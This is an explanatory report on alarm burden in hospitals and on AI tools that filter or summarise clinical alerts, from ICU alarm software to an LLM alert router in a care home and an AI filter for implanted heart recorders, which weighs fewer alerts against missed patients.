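# Human review of AI summaries and alerts in hospitals: effects on alarm burden and patient safety

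## Clinical alarms, AI summaries and the clinician who checks them

A clinical alarm is a sound or signal from a device attached to a patient, such as a heart monitor, a ventilator or an infusion pump. An alert is a message from software that reads patient data, such as a warning of possible sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Both are meant to bring staff to a patient who is getting worse, but most need no response. Alarm burden is the number of alarms and alerts a clinician must handle, per patient, bed or hour, together with the time they take.

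Hospitals use AI to reduce this burden. Some software filters alarms, and some estimates which patients will deteriorate. Large language models (LLMs), which read and write text, search and summarise patient records. A clinician usually checks the output and can accept, change or reject it, a step called human review. Hospitals hope these tools will give staff less to deal with while keeping patients as safe as before, but they can achieve one without the other.

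### How alarms and alerts arise

A bedside monitor compares each reading of heart rate, blood pressure or blood oxygen with a limit. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms of the international standard for medical alarm systems, in which a reading that breaches an alarm limit creates an alarm condition, and the monitor signals it. The limit can be a number or an algorithm's rule, and a reading can breach it and still be in the normal range for a human body. Technical faults, such as a disconnected sensor, also set off alarms. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, monitors in intensive care units (ICUs) logged almost 13.5 million alarm starts between August 2019 and June 2021, though only one unit's logs were complete for the whole period.

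A software alert can draw on several parts of a patient's record. *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI* (Barry, Purdue and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool planned for a cardiothoracic ICU, which treats patients after heart and chest surgery. The tool would combine laboratory results, vital signs, medications and patient history into risk scores for complications such as stroke or acute kidney injury. Software of this kind sends an alert when a score crosses a chosen threshold. The alert is a forecast based on the record, so it can miss recent changes that nobody has entered yet. Staff in the unit pointed out that nurses may enter vital signs only every few hours, and even later on a busy shift.

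### Where the 80 to 99% estimate comes from

A non-actionable alarm requires no clinical response, whether or not the measurement was correct. For example, a patient brushing their teeth can cause a false alarm by shaking the sensor leads enough to produce a signal that looks like a dangerous heart rhythm. An alarm for a brief, harmless dip in oxygen is based on a correct measurement but also requires no action from the nurse.

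The usual estimate is that 80 to 99% of alarms are non-actionable. It goes back at least to April 2013, when the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued a warning on alarm safety. ECRI's *Joint Commission Releases Sentinel Event Alert on Alarm Hazards* (2013) gives the Commission's range as 85 to 99%. McFarlane, Doig and colleagues (2018) put it at 80 to 99.4% in *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, and *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* (August 2026) still repeats 85 to 99%.

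Lawless's *Crying wolf* (1994) recorded 2,176 alarms in a week in a children's ICU, of which 5.5% led to a change in therapy. In Tsien and Fackler's *Poor prognosis for existing monitors in the intensive care unit* (1997), 86% of 2,942 alarms were false and another 6% were true but irrelevant. Results were somewhat better in adult units, where Chambrin, Ravaux and Calvelo-Aros's *Multicentric study of monitoring alarms in the adult intensive care unit (ICU)* (1999) found that 25.8% of alarms had some consequence.

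The widest collection of such counts is *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016), which covers 24 observational studies from a search that ended in April 2015. The share of alarms that were actionable ranged from under 1% to 36%. On adult wards it was 20 to 36%, so the familiar range is too pessimistic for those wards. One of the figures below 1% covers only one type of heart-rhythm alarm. All but one of the studies were single-hospital studies, and only four met the reviewers' criteria for a lower risk of bias.

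The percentage also depends on definitions. Chambrin and her co-authors counted repositioning a sensor as a consequence of an alarm. Klopfenstein's group does not count it as an intervention, and under that rule the 25.8% figure would be lower. There is good evidence that most alarms need no response, but not for a precise percentage in a hospital in 2026.

### Sensitivity, predictive value and rare conditions

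Better software does not eliminate the problem, because when few patients deteriorate, even a fairly accurate model can raise more false alerts than true ones. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 20 will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. A model raises alerts for 18 of them, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, is 90%. It also raises false alerts for 98 of the 980 patients who will stay well, or 10%. Of the 116 alerts staff receive, 18 are true, so the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true, is about 16%.

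| Invented example, 1,000 patients | True cases | Alerts for true cases | False alerts | Missed cases | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare condition | 20 | 18 | 98 | 2 | 90% | 16% |
| Common condition, same model | 200 | 180 | 80 | 20 | 90% | 69% |
| Rare condition, stricter threshold | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 60% | 55% |

The model performs equally well in the top two rows, which differ only in the number of sick patients. When few patients are sick, false alerts from the healthy majority outnumber the true ones. A stricter threshold raises the PPV but misses six more sick patients. Chambrin and her co-authors found the same pattern in real monitors, measuring a sensitivity of 97% and a PPV of 27%.

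To measure how often false alarms interrupt staff, which neither figure does, researchers divide the number of false alarms by patient-hours, the hours of monitoring added up over all patients. In the invented hospital, 98 false alerts over 24,000 patient-hours come to 0.004 per patient-hour, or about two a day on a 20-bed ward. Bedside monitors produce far more, with 1.6 false alarms per patient-hour based on the counts in *Crying wolf* and 8.5 based on those of Tsien and Fackler. Different counting methods may explain part of the gap between the two studies, since busy staff kept the tally in *Crying wolf* and a trained observer kept it for Tsien and Fackler.

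### Alarm fatigue

The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2019) defines alarm fatigue as a clinician responding more slowly or less often after too many alarms. The danger is that a nurse will miss one of the few alarms that matter.

Reports of harm are numerous but hard to interpret. ECRI (2013) cites 98 alarm-related events that hospitals reported to the Joint Commission between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them deaths, and notes that such events are under-reported. The Joint Commission's *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) cites more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years in a US Food and Drug Administration database. The label "alarm-related" is broad. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who died of breathing trouble after staff switched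 the alarms off following an operation and did not switch them back on. Staff may leave a monitor silenced because of fatigue, but they may also simply forget to turn it back on.

Only two of the studies in the 2016 *Systematic Review* directly measured whether nurses respond more slowly when there are more alarms. On an adult ward, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found that nurses took 57.6 seconds to reach the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to reach those with the fewest, but found no link between response time and false alarms in particular. Bonafide and colleagues found that nurses caring for children responded more slowly as the number of non-actionable alarms in the preceding two hours rose. Nurses with many alarms often also have sicker patients and more work, so neither result shows that alarm fatigue caused the slower responses.

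### What staff in one cardiothoracic ICU say

Barry and colleagues published their field study in October 2026 but collected the data over three days in November 2023, so the data predate much of today's clinical AI. They interviewed 14 people in one US unit: seven nurses, three physician assistants or nurse practitioners, and four physicians. All 14 brought up alarm fatigue. One nurse estimated that about 85% of alarms were false and added, "You are obligated by ethics to check every one of them." A physician judged that at least 99% of the alerts in the electronic record were unhelpful and that most colleagues ignored them.

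The unit already had a sepsis prediction tool, but staff rarely used it, partly because they suspected that the hospital-wide algorithm confused sepsis with cardiogenic shock (a failure of the heart to pump enough blood), which is common after heart surgery and can look very similar. One clinician had also worked with sepsis warnings elsewhere that arrived about four hours late, when the patient might already have recovered or been through the crisis.

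When the researchers asked how confident a prediction should be before it triggers an alert, the answers ranged from 75% to practically 100%. Given the arithmetic above, these thresholds are very demanding. If a model's probabilities are accurate, alerts sent only above 75% will have a PPV of at least 75%, but for a rare condition that threshold is likely to miss many true cases. Staff who ask for few, reliable alerts may not realise that this would also mean more missed patients. Barry and colleagues suggest that predictions might be shown on a screen for staff to consult, without an audible alarm. However, the participants had no prototype in front of them, and what people want from an imagined tool may differ from how they use a real one.

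### Four positions for the reviewer, and suppression

A clinician can occupy any of four positions in relation to these systems, and the position determines what the clinician can see.

Clinicians set alarm limits before any alarm sounds. *Alarm Management in Intensive Care* (Mosch, Sümer and colleagues, 2024) draws on 102 hours of shadowing in a German ICU, where physicians set the limits and nurses put them into effect. The unit had no standard for doing this, and staff reacted case by case. The researchers also described a planned system that would suggest new limits when the current ones no longer suited a patient. Accepting one suggestion would affect many later alarms. Physicians welcomed the prospect of fewer alarms, while nurses worried about whether the system would work and whether colleagues would trust it too much.

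In prior review, someone checks an alert before the ward sees it. McFarlane and colleagues describe a version in which an experienced nurse or doctor sorts alarms from a remote console. This spares the bedside nurse interruptions and wasted walks, but the hospital has to pay the reviewers, they get tired, and responsibility for the patient is split between two people. Hospitals have long done this informally. Physicians in the German unit, for example, relied on nurses to filter the monitors' alarms.

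After an alert reaches the ward, the clinician uses an AI summary of the patient's record to work out what caused the alert and whether to act.

**Editing an AI draft.** An LLM writes a document, such as a summary of a hospital stay, and a clinician corrects it before it enters the record. This mostly affects clinicians' paperwork, not the alarms they handle.

Suppression differs from all four because software withholds the alert and no clinician sees it. Suppose a filter in the invented hospital removes 90 of the 98 false alerts and two of the 18 true ones. Staff now receive 24 alerts instead of 116, and the PPV rises from 16% to 67%, but the number of missed patients doubles from two to four. Staff would notice the drop in alerts immediately, but unless somebody audited the withheld alerts, they would learn of the two extra missed patients only when those patients became visibly ill. A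 nurse doing prior review could make the same two mistakes, but the nurse could first open the chart or telephone the ward, and others could check the nurse's decision. However, somebody would still have to handle all 116 alerts. A wide alarm limit can also hide a sick patient, but a clinician knows the limit and can change it.

Ren, Qu and Sun (2026), in *Human-centered digital ecosystem*, suggest that AI could rank, consolidate or filter low-value information before it reaches clinicians, under human oversight. General proposals like this can obscure the difference between ranking and filtering. Clinicians can still reach every item in a ranked list, but nobody looks at the individual items a filter removes, so oversight of those removals can only mean checking the filter's overall record. Ren and colleagues also warn that digital tools can move the checking work to another group of staff,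 which is a reason to count the reviewer's time as part of the burden.

### How a summary can help and how it can harm

An AI summary can reduce alarm burden in two ways. If the model processes the record before an alert goes out, and its output determines whether the alert is sent, staff may receive fewer alerts. If the summary comes with or after the alert, staff receive the same number of alerts but may spend less time on each.

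To judge an alarm, a nurse may have to find out which patient it concerns, interrupt another task, walk to the room and look up the vital signs. McFarlane and colleagues tested a wearable device that made this information easier to get, with 16 nurses in a simulated 20-bed unit. The median response time to important alarms fell from 8.12 to 3.27 minutes. The experiment shows that nurses can handle alarms faster without a reduction in the number of alarms. However, the device was not an LLM, the patients were simulated, and the lead author worked for Philips, which makes patient monitors.

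An AI summary can harm patients through hallucinations or omissions. A hallucination is a statement that the patient's record does not support, such as a report that the patient has received antibiotics when the chart contains only the order for them. An omission is a clinically relevant fact that the summary leaves out, such as a blood thinner taken by a patient who is about to have a procedure. Omissions are harder to catch because the reader can find them only by going through the record, which uses up the time the summary was meant to save. Clinicians under pressure may skip that step, especially because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias).

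### Why fewer alarms need not mean safer patients

The 2016 *Systematic Review* includes a 1997 randomised trial by Rheineck-Leyssius and colleagues in patients recovering from anaesthesia. Lowering the blood-oxygen alarm limit from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but it also raised the share of patients with true oxygen shortage lasting over a minute from 2% to 6%, which a count of alarms alone would not show.

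Most later studies have counted alarms and measured little else. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reviewed nine studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that researchers rarely measured what happened to patients. Setting alarm limits for each patient cut non-actionable alarms by up to 43% in one study, but total alarms rose in another. Klopfenstein and colleagues say it is unknown whether fewer alarms reduce alarm fatigue, and point out that researchers had no validated questionnaire for it until recently.

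Deaths are rare, so a small study can easily miss an increase, and finding no significant rise does not show that patients are as safe as before. Non-inferiority is a stronger finding, which means that a new practice is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. If the margin is one extra death per 1,000 patients, the study must have enough patients to rule out any larger increase with reasonable confidence.

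## Bedside monitors: software that shows nurses their alarm history

Busy nurses often silence a recurring alarm without changing its limit, and staff can then stop noticing how often it sounds. Mosch and colleagues observed a German ICU where nurses and physicians adapted to recurring alarms without realizing it. Software can count the repeats and show the count to the nurse, who decides whether the limit still suits the patient.

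### Alarm Advisor

Philips's Alarm Advisor uses simple rules to decide when to show nurses an alarm's recent history. In *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (2018), Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues tried it in a 56-bed medical ICU at a US academic hospital. They set the software to react when, within 30 minutes, staff had silenced the same alarm five times or the reading had been beyond its limit more than 20% of the time. The next time someone silenced the alarm at the bedside, a window opened showing its history. The nurse could change the limit from that window or close it, and the software never changed a setting itself. Silencing an alarm from outside the room counted towards the five but didn't open the window, so nurses saw it only when they were next to the patient.

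Alarm Advisor covered medium-priority alarms for readings beyond a limit, including heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen and arterial pressure (measured through a line in an artery). It left out high-priority alarms, such as those for an extremely fast heart rate, and all alarms for irregular rhythms. If a nurse widened a heart-rate limit too far, the high-priority alarm was therefore still in place.

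The researchers counted alarms for two months before the installation, allowed staff two months to get used to the software, and then counted alarms for another two months.

| Alarm type | Alarms per bed-hour, before → after | Change | Minutes in alarm per bed-hour, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 1.00 → 0.91 | −9.3% | 2.84 → 2.62 | −7.8% |
| Breathing rate | 1.46 → 1.29 | −11.8% | 0.23 → 0.20 | −13.3% |
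| Arterial pressure (per hour with an arterial line) | 5.36 → 4.51 | −15.9% | 1.95 → 1.77 | −9.3% |
| Blood oxygen | 1.10 → 1.09 | −0.3%, not significant | 0.34 → 0.34 | −0.7%, not significant |
| All four types | 3.82 → 3.64 | −4.7% | 3.50 → 3.29 | −6.0% |
| All medium- and high-priority alarms | 6.47 → 6.29 | −2.8% | 8.21 → 8.20 | −0.1%, not significant |

Most of these decreases are statistically significant but small. At these rates, a nurse looking after two patients for 12 hours would hear about 151 alarms instead of 155. The total time in alarm did not change, because alarms the software did not cover lasted slightly longer than before. The largest percentage decrease was in arterial pressure alarms per hour of arterial monitoring. However, more patients had arterial lines in the second phase, and the number of these alarms rose from 9,769 to 13,622.

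Blood-oxygen alarms were the only type that did not fall significantly. The unit had already lowered the oxygen limit from 90% to 88% and lengthened the delay before the alarm sounds from 10 to 15 seconds. Ruppel and colleagues suggest that nurses may have been unwilling to lower the limit further. The second phase also coincided with the peak season for influenza and other respiratory viruses, which may have increased the number of oxygen alarms.

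Winter could also have affected the other results. The unit normally has more and sicker patients in winter, and average scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, were worse in the second phase. Very sick patients move less, so they set off fewer false alarms, and nurses may adjust their alarm settings more carefully. Either effect could have reduced alarms without the software. High-priority alarms, which Alarm Advisor did not address, hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against a purely seasonal explanation, because these alarms have different causes and may not follow the same seasonal pattern.

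A more serious problem is that 70% of the nurses who answered the survey said they rarely or never saw the window. Ruppel and colleagues had no record of how often it opened or whether nurses changed a limit in response, so the study cannot show that the nurses' decisions caused the reduction.

Nurses reported some relief. The share who said alarms disturbed their work fell from 66.7% to 45.5%, and the share who had seen urgent alarms go unanswered at least sometimes in the previous four weeks fell from 43.9% to 25.0%. Their median estimate of the time spent on unnecessary alarms stayed at 20 minutes per patient per shift. Only 44 of the unit's 130 nurses answered the second survey, compared with 66 for the first.

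The researchers reviewed deaths and resuscitations in both phases and found none linked to alarm management. They did not report a comparison of overall death rates. The second phase had 659 patients, so finding no such cases is still compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 220.

Philips staff trained the nurses in the 2018 study, and the company employed at least one of the study's authors. An evidence sheet from Philips (2026) still presents the study, and Bråberg and colleagues cite it when they suggest alarm advisor systems to relieve ICU nurses. One small before-and-after study in a single unit is weak evidence for that suggestion.

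### CalmWave at Wellstar

CalmWave, a Seattle company, sells software that also recommends new alarm limits. Its hospital partner is Wellstar Health System in Georgia, whose venture arm, Catalyst by Wellstar, has invested in the company. Almost all public information about the software's results comes from CalmWave and Wellstar.

The best-known result is an estimate that new alarm settings would have removed 58% of non-actionable alarms in one ICU. According to Catalyst by Wellstar's *CalmWave Advances Pilot After Demonstrating Potential To Improve Safety in Bedside Monitoring*, CalmWave used the ICU's past data, including monitor signals, alarms and medications, to calculate new default limits for the unit and new settings for individual patients. Staff had not yet used any of the recommendations at the bedside, which Catalyst left to the next phase.

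An analysis of old data cannot show what would have happened to patients under the new limits, because the nurses who treated them heard the original alarms. Suppose a patient's blood oxygen fell to 89%, the alarm sounded, and the level recovered after a nurse repositioned the patient. In the data this looks like a brief, harmless dip, and a lower limit would remove the alarm. But without the alarm, the nurse might not have come and the level might have kept falling. The analysis also could not show whether nurses would accept the recommendations or respond faster to the remaining alarms.

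Wellstar then tried the software live in the cardiac ICU of its Kennestone hospital, starting in December 2024. *CalmWave’s pilot demonstrates 58% reduction in non-actionable ICU alarms*, from Catalyst by Wellstar, gives results for the first six weeks. Average daily alarms from bedside monitors fell from 1,635 to 873, or 47%. Catalyst also reports that interruptions fell from 68 to 36 an hour, but these are the daily figures divided by 24. It reports that patients' exposure to alarms fell from 25 to 14.4 hours per stay, though this depends partly on how long patients stay.

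The fall in alarms during live use is large, but it counts all bedside monitor alarms, while the 58% counts only non-actionable ones. Catalyst does not report how many patients were in the unit before and after, or how ill they were, and there was no comparison unit. It also does not report deaths, resuscitations or other patient outcomes, only that nurses who followed the recommendations learned of deterioration "up to 15 minutes earlier". It gives this maximum without an average or the number of patients.

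Later publicity blurred the difference between the retrospective analysis and the live pilot. Tech Square ATL's July 2025 article *Turning Down the Noise* says the analysis came first and the pilot was meant to reproduce its 50 to 58% reduction. In a press release that November, CalmWave (2025) said it had cut non-actionable alarms by 58% "in 30 days" during operations at Wellstar. Unless the live unit later reached exactly the same figure, the release presents the retrospective result as a live one. No peer-reviewed report of the pilot appears to exist. Catalyst has a financial interest in good results, and CalmWave lists it among the investors in a further $4.4 million funding round.

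Clinicians put the recommended limits into effect, but Catalyst does not report how many recommendations they rejected or changed, so their part in the live result is also unclear. A nurse who accepts a setting for one patient can watch how that patient does, but a manager who approves a new default changes the alarms for every patient without an individual setting. Staff in Mosch and colleagues' study wanted to understand and trace a system's suggestions before trusting them. CalmWave says its software shows the data and reasoning behind each suggestion, but it is unknown whether nurses at Kennestone had time to examine them.

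### An LLM that filters alerts in a care home

With Alarm Advisor and CalmWave, a person changes the settings. Nahid, Ahad and Inoue (2025), in *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities*, tested a system that decides on each alert itself. They used video of lunches in three dining rooms at a Japanese care home specialising in dementia, recorded over seven days. The recordings showed 28 residents and four nurses, and each session lasted 30 to 60 minutes.

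The system is meant to warn nurses before a resident falls. It processes each alert in five steps:

1. Image software tracks residents and nurses, predicts how each resident will move next and raises an alert for unusual movement, such as a sudden attempt to stand.
2. Fixed rules discard the alert if the movement is not urgent, if the nurse is too far away to arrive in time, or if the resident is fully dependent and so already has a nurse alongside.
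3. The system calculates a delay as 0.5 × (1 − urgency) + 0.25 × nurse workload + 0.25 × a score for the resident's condition. Urgent alerts go out sooner, and busy nurses receive alerts later.
4. GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI, receives a written description of the situation, rates its priority and chooses a nurse. The system drops alerts rated below a threshold.
5. If the chosen nurse does not acknowledge the alert in time, the system sends it to another nurse.

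Nahid and colleagues report that this cut the average number of alerts per nurse by 72.5% compared with a system that sends every alert to all four nurses. Sending each alert to only one nurse would cut the average by 75%, without an LLM and without withholding any alerts. The 72.5% reduction is therefore weak evidence of how well the system recognises unnecessary alerts.

To check for missed events, the researchers reviewed the video and marked the moments when staff had called a nurse to a genuine problem. The false negative rate, measured against these marks, fell from 79% under the comparison system to 2.3%. This rate evidently counts alerts that went to the wrong nurse as well as missed events, because the comparison system alerted everybody and so could not have missed 79% of events.

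Whenever the full system sent no alert, none was needed according to the video marks. The same was true of the fixed rules and delays without the LLM. GPT-4 mainly helped by choosing the right nurse, and overall accuracy rose from 78% with rules to 98% with the LLM. These results are encouraging for routing alerts, but they are no evidence that an LLM is better than simple rules at deciding which alerts to withhold.

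The check also could not count risks that both the staff and the system missed, because the researchers marked only the moments when staff intervened. The footage covered at most about 21 hours of lunches and no nights.

The distance rule is a particular concern because the published algorithm discards an alert when the nurse cannot reach the resident before the resident stands up. This saves the nurse a trip that would be too late to prevent a fall, but the nurse could still help a resident who has fallen. The system logs the alerts it suppresses, so managers could audit them later, but that would not help the resident at the time.

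The nurses served lunch and looked after residents as usual, with no instructions from the researchers. The researchers ran the software on the recordings, so nobody received an alert, acknowledged one or overruled the system. The study therefore cannot show how human review would affect the results. It also did not measure falls, injuries or any other outcome for residents.

### Alarm reduction without AI

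Hospitals have reported equally large reductions without AI. In 2019, Lewis and Oster introduced CEASE, a set of nursing practices in which staff communicate about alarm settings, change electrodes daily, check whether each patient still needs monitoring, set limits for the individual patient and receive continuing education. They reported 31% fewer alarms, according to *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* (Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues, 2026). Lewis and Oster's research questions covered alarms and nurses' perceptions, but not patient outcomes.

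The 31% fall is far larger than the 2.8% fall with Alarm Advisor, but Ruppel's unit had already spent several years reducing its alarms, so it had fewer easy reductions left to make. CEASE can also remove alarms without widening limits. Fresh electrodes give a cleaner signal, which prevents false alarms without making the monitor less likely to detect a real problem, whereas a wider limit always reduces the warning nurses get.

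Topçu and colleagues added a cheap laminated checklist under each monitor to the CEASE bundle and tested it with 115 ICU nurses in Istanbul. After 15 days, response times to medium-priority alarms in the unit with the checklist had fallen from 35.5 to 30.1 seconds. In the comparison units, the average response time to these alarms and its spread were identical in two 24-hour observations 15 days apart, which is unlikely with real measurements. The researchers did not measure patient outcomes. *CEASE Bundle Standardizes Alarm Management*, from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, describes another use of the bundle, at the Mayo Clinic in Jacksonville. That project relied on a survey, in which 83% of nurses found the bundle helpful.

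Changes to alarm limits and delays have produced even larger falls. The 43% reduction in non-actionable alarms that Ferreira and colleagues cite came from adjusting heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by about 15%. Two studies in children's hospitals also tracked emergencies, though the figures here come from Philips's own summaries. Philips's *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026) reports that in a 2020 study by Pater and colleagues, initial alarm notifications fell from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day, with no change in emergency team calls or transfers to intensive care. Yang and colleagues (2025) used rule-based alarm delays and cut median alarms by 75% in a children's ICU and 82% in a second unit. The reduction was still 74% after two years, and Philips (2026) reports no increase in code blue events (emergency calls for a patient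 whose heart or breathing has stopped).

The closest non-AI equivalent to Alarm Advisor is a paper printout. *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* reports a randomised trial that Bonafide, Localio and colleagues ran on eight wards of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia in 2015 and 2016. On four of the wards, the charge nurse received a daily sheet listing up to four patients with the most alarms, with their alarm types and current settings. Staff discussed these patients in their regular safety meeting and decided what to change.

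Patients whose alarms staff discussed at meetings had 135 fewer alarms per day afterwards. Comparable patients whom staff did not discuss also had 38 fewer, because patients chosen when their alarm counts are high tend to have fewer alarms later anyway. The difference, 97 alarms per day, is a better estimate of the meetings' effect than the full 135.

Across whole wards, alarms changed by only two per patient-day compared with the control wards, a difference that could easily be chance. Staff discussed fewer than one patient per ward per day, and each ward had about 17 patients. Averaged over the whole ward, 97 fewer alarms for one patient is roughly five fewer per patient-day, too small a drop for the trial to detect reliably.

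The trial also gives some evidence that showing staff the alarm history helps only when they act on it. When staff changed a patient's monitoring, that patient's alarms fell much more than those of patients on the control wards. Patients whom staff discussed without changing anything did no better than the controls, although this group was small. The most common change was to stop monitoring the child, which made up 32% of the agreed changes, while widening the heart-rate limits made up 13%.

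An earlier study in the same hospital's ICU, *Impact of a Safety Huddle–Based Intervention on Monitor Alarm Rates* (2017), found a similar reduction of 116 alarms per day among less severely ill children with many alarms. Staff changed alarm settings for 42% of the patients discussed in the meetings and 24% of the comparison patients. The study found no code blue events or unexpected deterioration related to the meetings.

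In the randomised trial, Bonafide and colleagues checked every emergency call for the discussed patients until discharge. They found no code blue events and 26 calls to the rapid response team, the hospital staff who respond when a ward patient deteriorates. They reviewed the charts and judged that none of these calls resulted from the changes in monitoring. They did not report the number of calls for similar patients on the control wards, so it is unclear whether 26 was more than usual.

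## Implanted and home monitors: AI that withholds alerts before clinicians see them

Home and implanted monitors send alerts to a clinic over the internet. The company that runs the connection can filter out some alerts before staff see them. Nahid and colleagues tried this kind of filtering on recorded video from a care home, and heart clinics already use it with real patients.

### Heart recorders in Scotland

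An implantable loop recorder, about a third the size of an AAA battery, sits under the skin of the chest and records the heart's rhythm for up to three years. Most patients who get one have fainted without explanation or had a stroke of unknown cause, and their doctors hope to catch a rare abnormal rhythm. When the recorder detects a possible abnormality, it sends a short tracing to the clinic. Many of these alerts are false. Extra heartbeats can look like atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, and a weak signal can look like a pause in the heartbeat.

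Medtronic, which makes the recorders used in Scotland, filters these two types of alert with AccuRhythm AI, a neural network trained on more than a million expert-labelled tracings. The software withholds AF and pause alerts it classifies as false and passes on those it classifies as true or uncertain. Some alerts bypass the filter, including symptom-linked alerts, AF lasting over an hour and infrequent pauses. A cardiac physiologist at the clinic reviews everything that gets through.

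Four hospitals in the Scottish health service switched the filter on for all their recorder patients on 25 May 2025. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) compared alert counts before and after that date for 445 patients, 440 of whom had a recorder because of fainting. The number of alerts that staff reviewed fell 41.1%, from 4,261 to 2,509, and the filter withheld 1,007. On average, each patient had 3.94 fewer alerts (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 7.5).

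That average applies to few of the patients, because about 7% of them (roughly 31 people) produced more than 90% of the alerts. Most patients had hardly any alerts for the AI to withhold.

### How much of the fall came from the filter

Staff received 1,752 fewer alerts in the second period than in the first. The filter withheld 1,007 alerts, which accounts for 57% of the drop. Without the filter, staff would have received 3,516 alerts (2,509 + 1,007), still 745 fewer than in the first period, so something else explains the rest of the drop. Per patient, the filter accounts for about 2.3 of the 3.94 fewer alerts.

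The share of alerts the filter withheld while it was running, 1,007 of 3,516 (28.6%), is a better measure of its effect. The paper's abstract describes the fall from 4,261 to 2,509 alerts as a 29% reduction, but it is a 41.1% reduction.

| Site | Patients | Alerts reviewed, before → after | Change | Withheld by the filter | Change without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 2,360 → 1,203 | −1,157 | 599 | −558 |
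| 2 | 242 | 1,716 → 1,100 | −616 | 339 | −277 |
| 3 | 56 | 112 → 147 | +35 | 31 | +66 |
| 4 | 54 | 73 → 59 | −14 | 38 | +24 |
| All | 445 | 4,261 → 2,509 | −1,752 | 1,007 | −745 |

A shorter second period is one likely reason for the other 745. Alexander and colleagues state that both periods lasted 12 months, and therefore compare counts instead of rates. But their paper came out on 22 April 2026, less than 11 months after the switch-on, and a congress listing, *Use of artificial intelligence algorithm to increase productivity in ILR monitoring* (2026), shows that the team had presented the study eight days earlier. Unless the switch-on date is a misprint, the second period cannot have lasted a year. At the first period's rate, patients would produce 3,516 alerts in just under ten months, so a second period of that length would explain the whole gap.

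The filter is probably not the only reason for the fall in alerts, because the number of alerts before filtering also changed, rising at two sites and falling at the other two. When about 31 people produce nearly all the alerts, a change in a few of them can shift a site's total. Clinics may also have changed some recorders' settings, and 104 patients had connection interruptions that may have stopped alerts from arriving. The study had no comparison group without the filter. No site had a statistically significant fall on its own, and two thirds of the overall fall came from one site with 93 patients.

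The 28.6% figure avoids most of these problems because both of its numbers come from the same period. It is also consistent with other results from clinics, where the filter has reduced false alerts by less than in its maker's tests. Medtronic's *AccuRhythm AI algorithms* reports reductions of 88 to 90% in false AF alerts and 78 to 97% in false pause alerts, depending on the recorder model. *Optimising implantable loop recorder alerts with artificial intelligence* (Arabia, Calvi and colleagues, 2025), a study of 800 patients, found reductions of 33% and 62% respectively. All the remaining false alerts came from patients whose recorders picked up a weak signal, so careful placement of the device could prevent some of them without filtering.

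Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow*, compared implanted heart monitors across 140 US clinics. Medtronic's newer model, which has the AI filter, produced about half as many non-actionable alerts per patient as the company's models without it. The patients and devices also differed in other ways, so the filter may not explain the whole gap. Two of the authors worked for Medtronic.

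Staff still have many false alerts to review. In *Accuracy of implantable loop recorders*, Kamsani, Middeldorp and colleagues had physicians check alerts from four manufacturers' devices. For Medtronic's newer recorder with AccuRhythm, 44% of the alerts were false even after filtering (PPV 0.56). The filter does not cover alerts for slow or fast heart rates, and most of those were false.

The time the Scottish clinics saved is much less certain than the number of alerts the filter withheld. Alexander and colleagues estimate that the four sites together saved 185 to 218 hours a year, or about four hours a week. They did not time their own staff, but multiplied the 1,007 withheld alerts by 11 to 13 minutes, a figure from earlier research. In *Implantable cardiac monitors*, Bisignani, Cheung and colleagues (2024) timed nine reviewers in five hospitals, who took an average of 34 seconds per tracing.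 At that speed, reviewing 1,007 alerts would take about ten hours in total. The 34 seconds cover only the review session, not time spent contacting patients, while the 11 to 13 minutes are meant to cover all staff time per alert. A clinic would need to time its own staff to know how much it would save.

### True arrhythmias among the withheld alerts

Alexander and colleagues report no review of the 1,007 withheld alerts, and they did not assess what happened to patients. Their table lists 887 "false AF" and 120 "false pause" alerts, but the filter assigned these labels. Medtronic warns that the software may classify a true episode as false and suppress it.

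Medtronic's tests suggest that the filter rarely withholds true alerts. The company reports that, in the recorder that 438 of the 445 Scottish patients had, the filter kept 98.2% of true AF alerts and 99.9% of true pause alerts. If 1,000 of the alerts that reached the Scottish clinics were true AF, the filter would have withheld about 18 more. The pause figure matters more for patients who have fainted, because a long pause can cause a faint.

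These are the manufacturer's own numbers. The US regulator, the FDA (2023), cleared the filter for this recorder, but in its public summary it reported only that the results met the validation plan's criteria, without giving those criteria or the sensitivity. Kamsani and colleagues examined only alerts that had reached clinics, so their study shows how many false alerts get through but not how many true ones the filters withhold.

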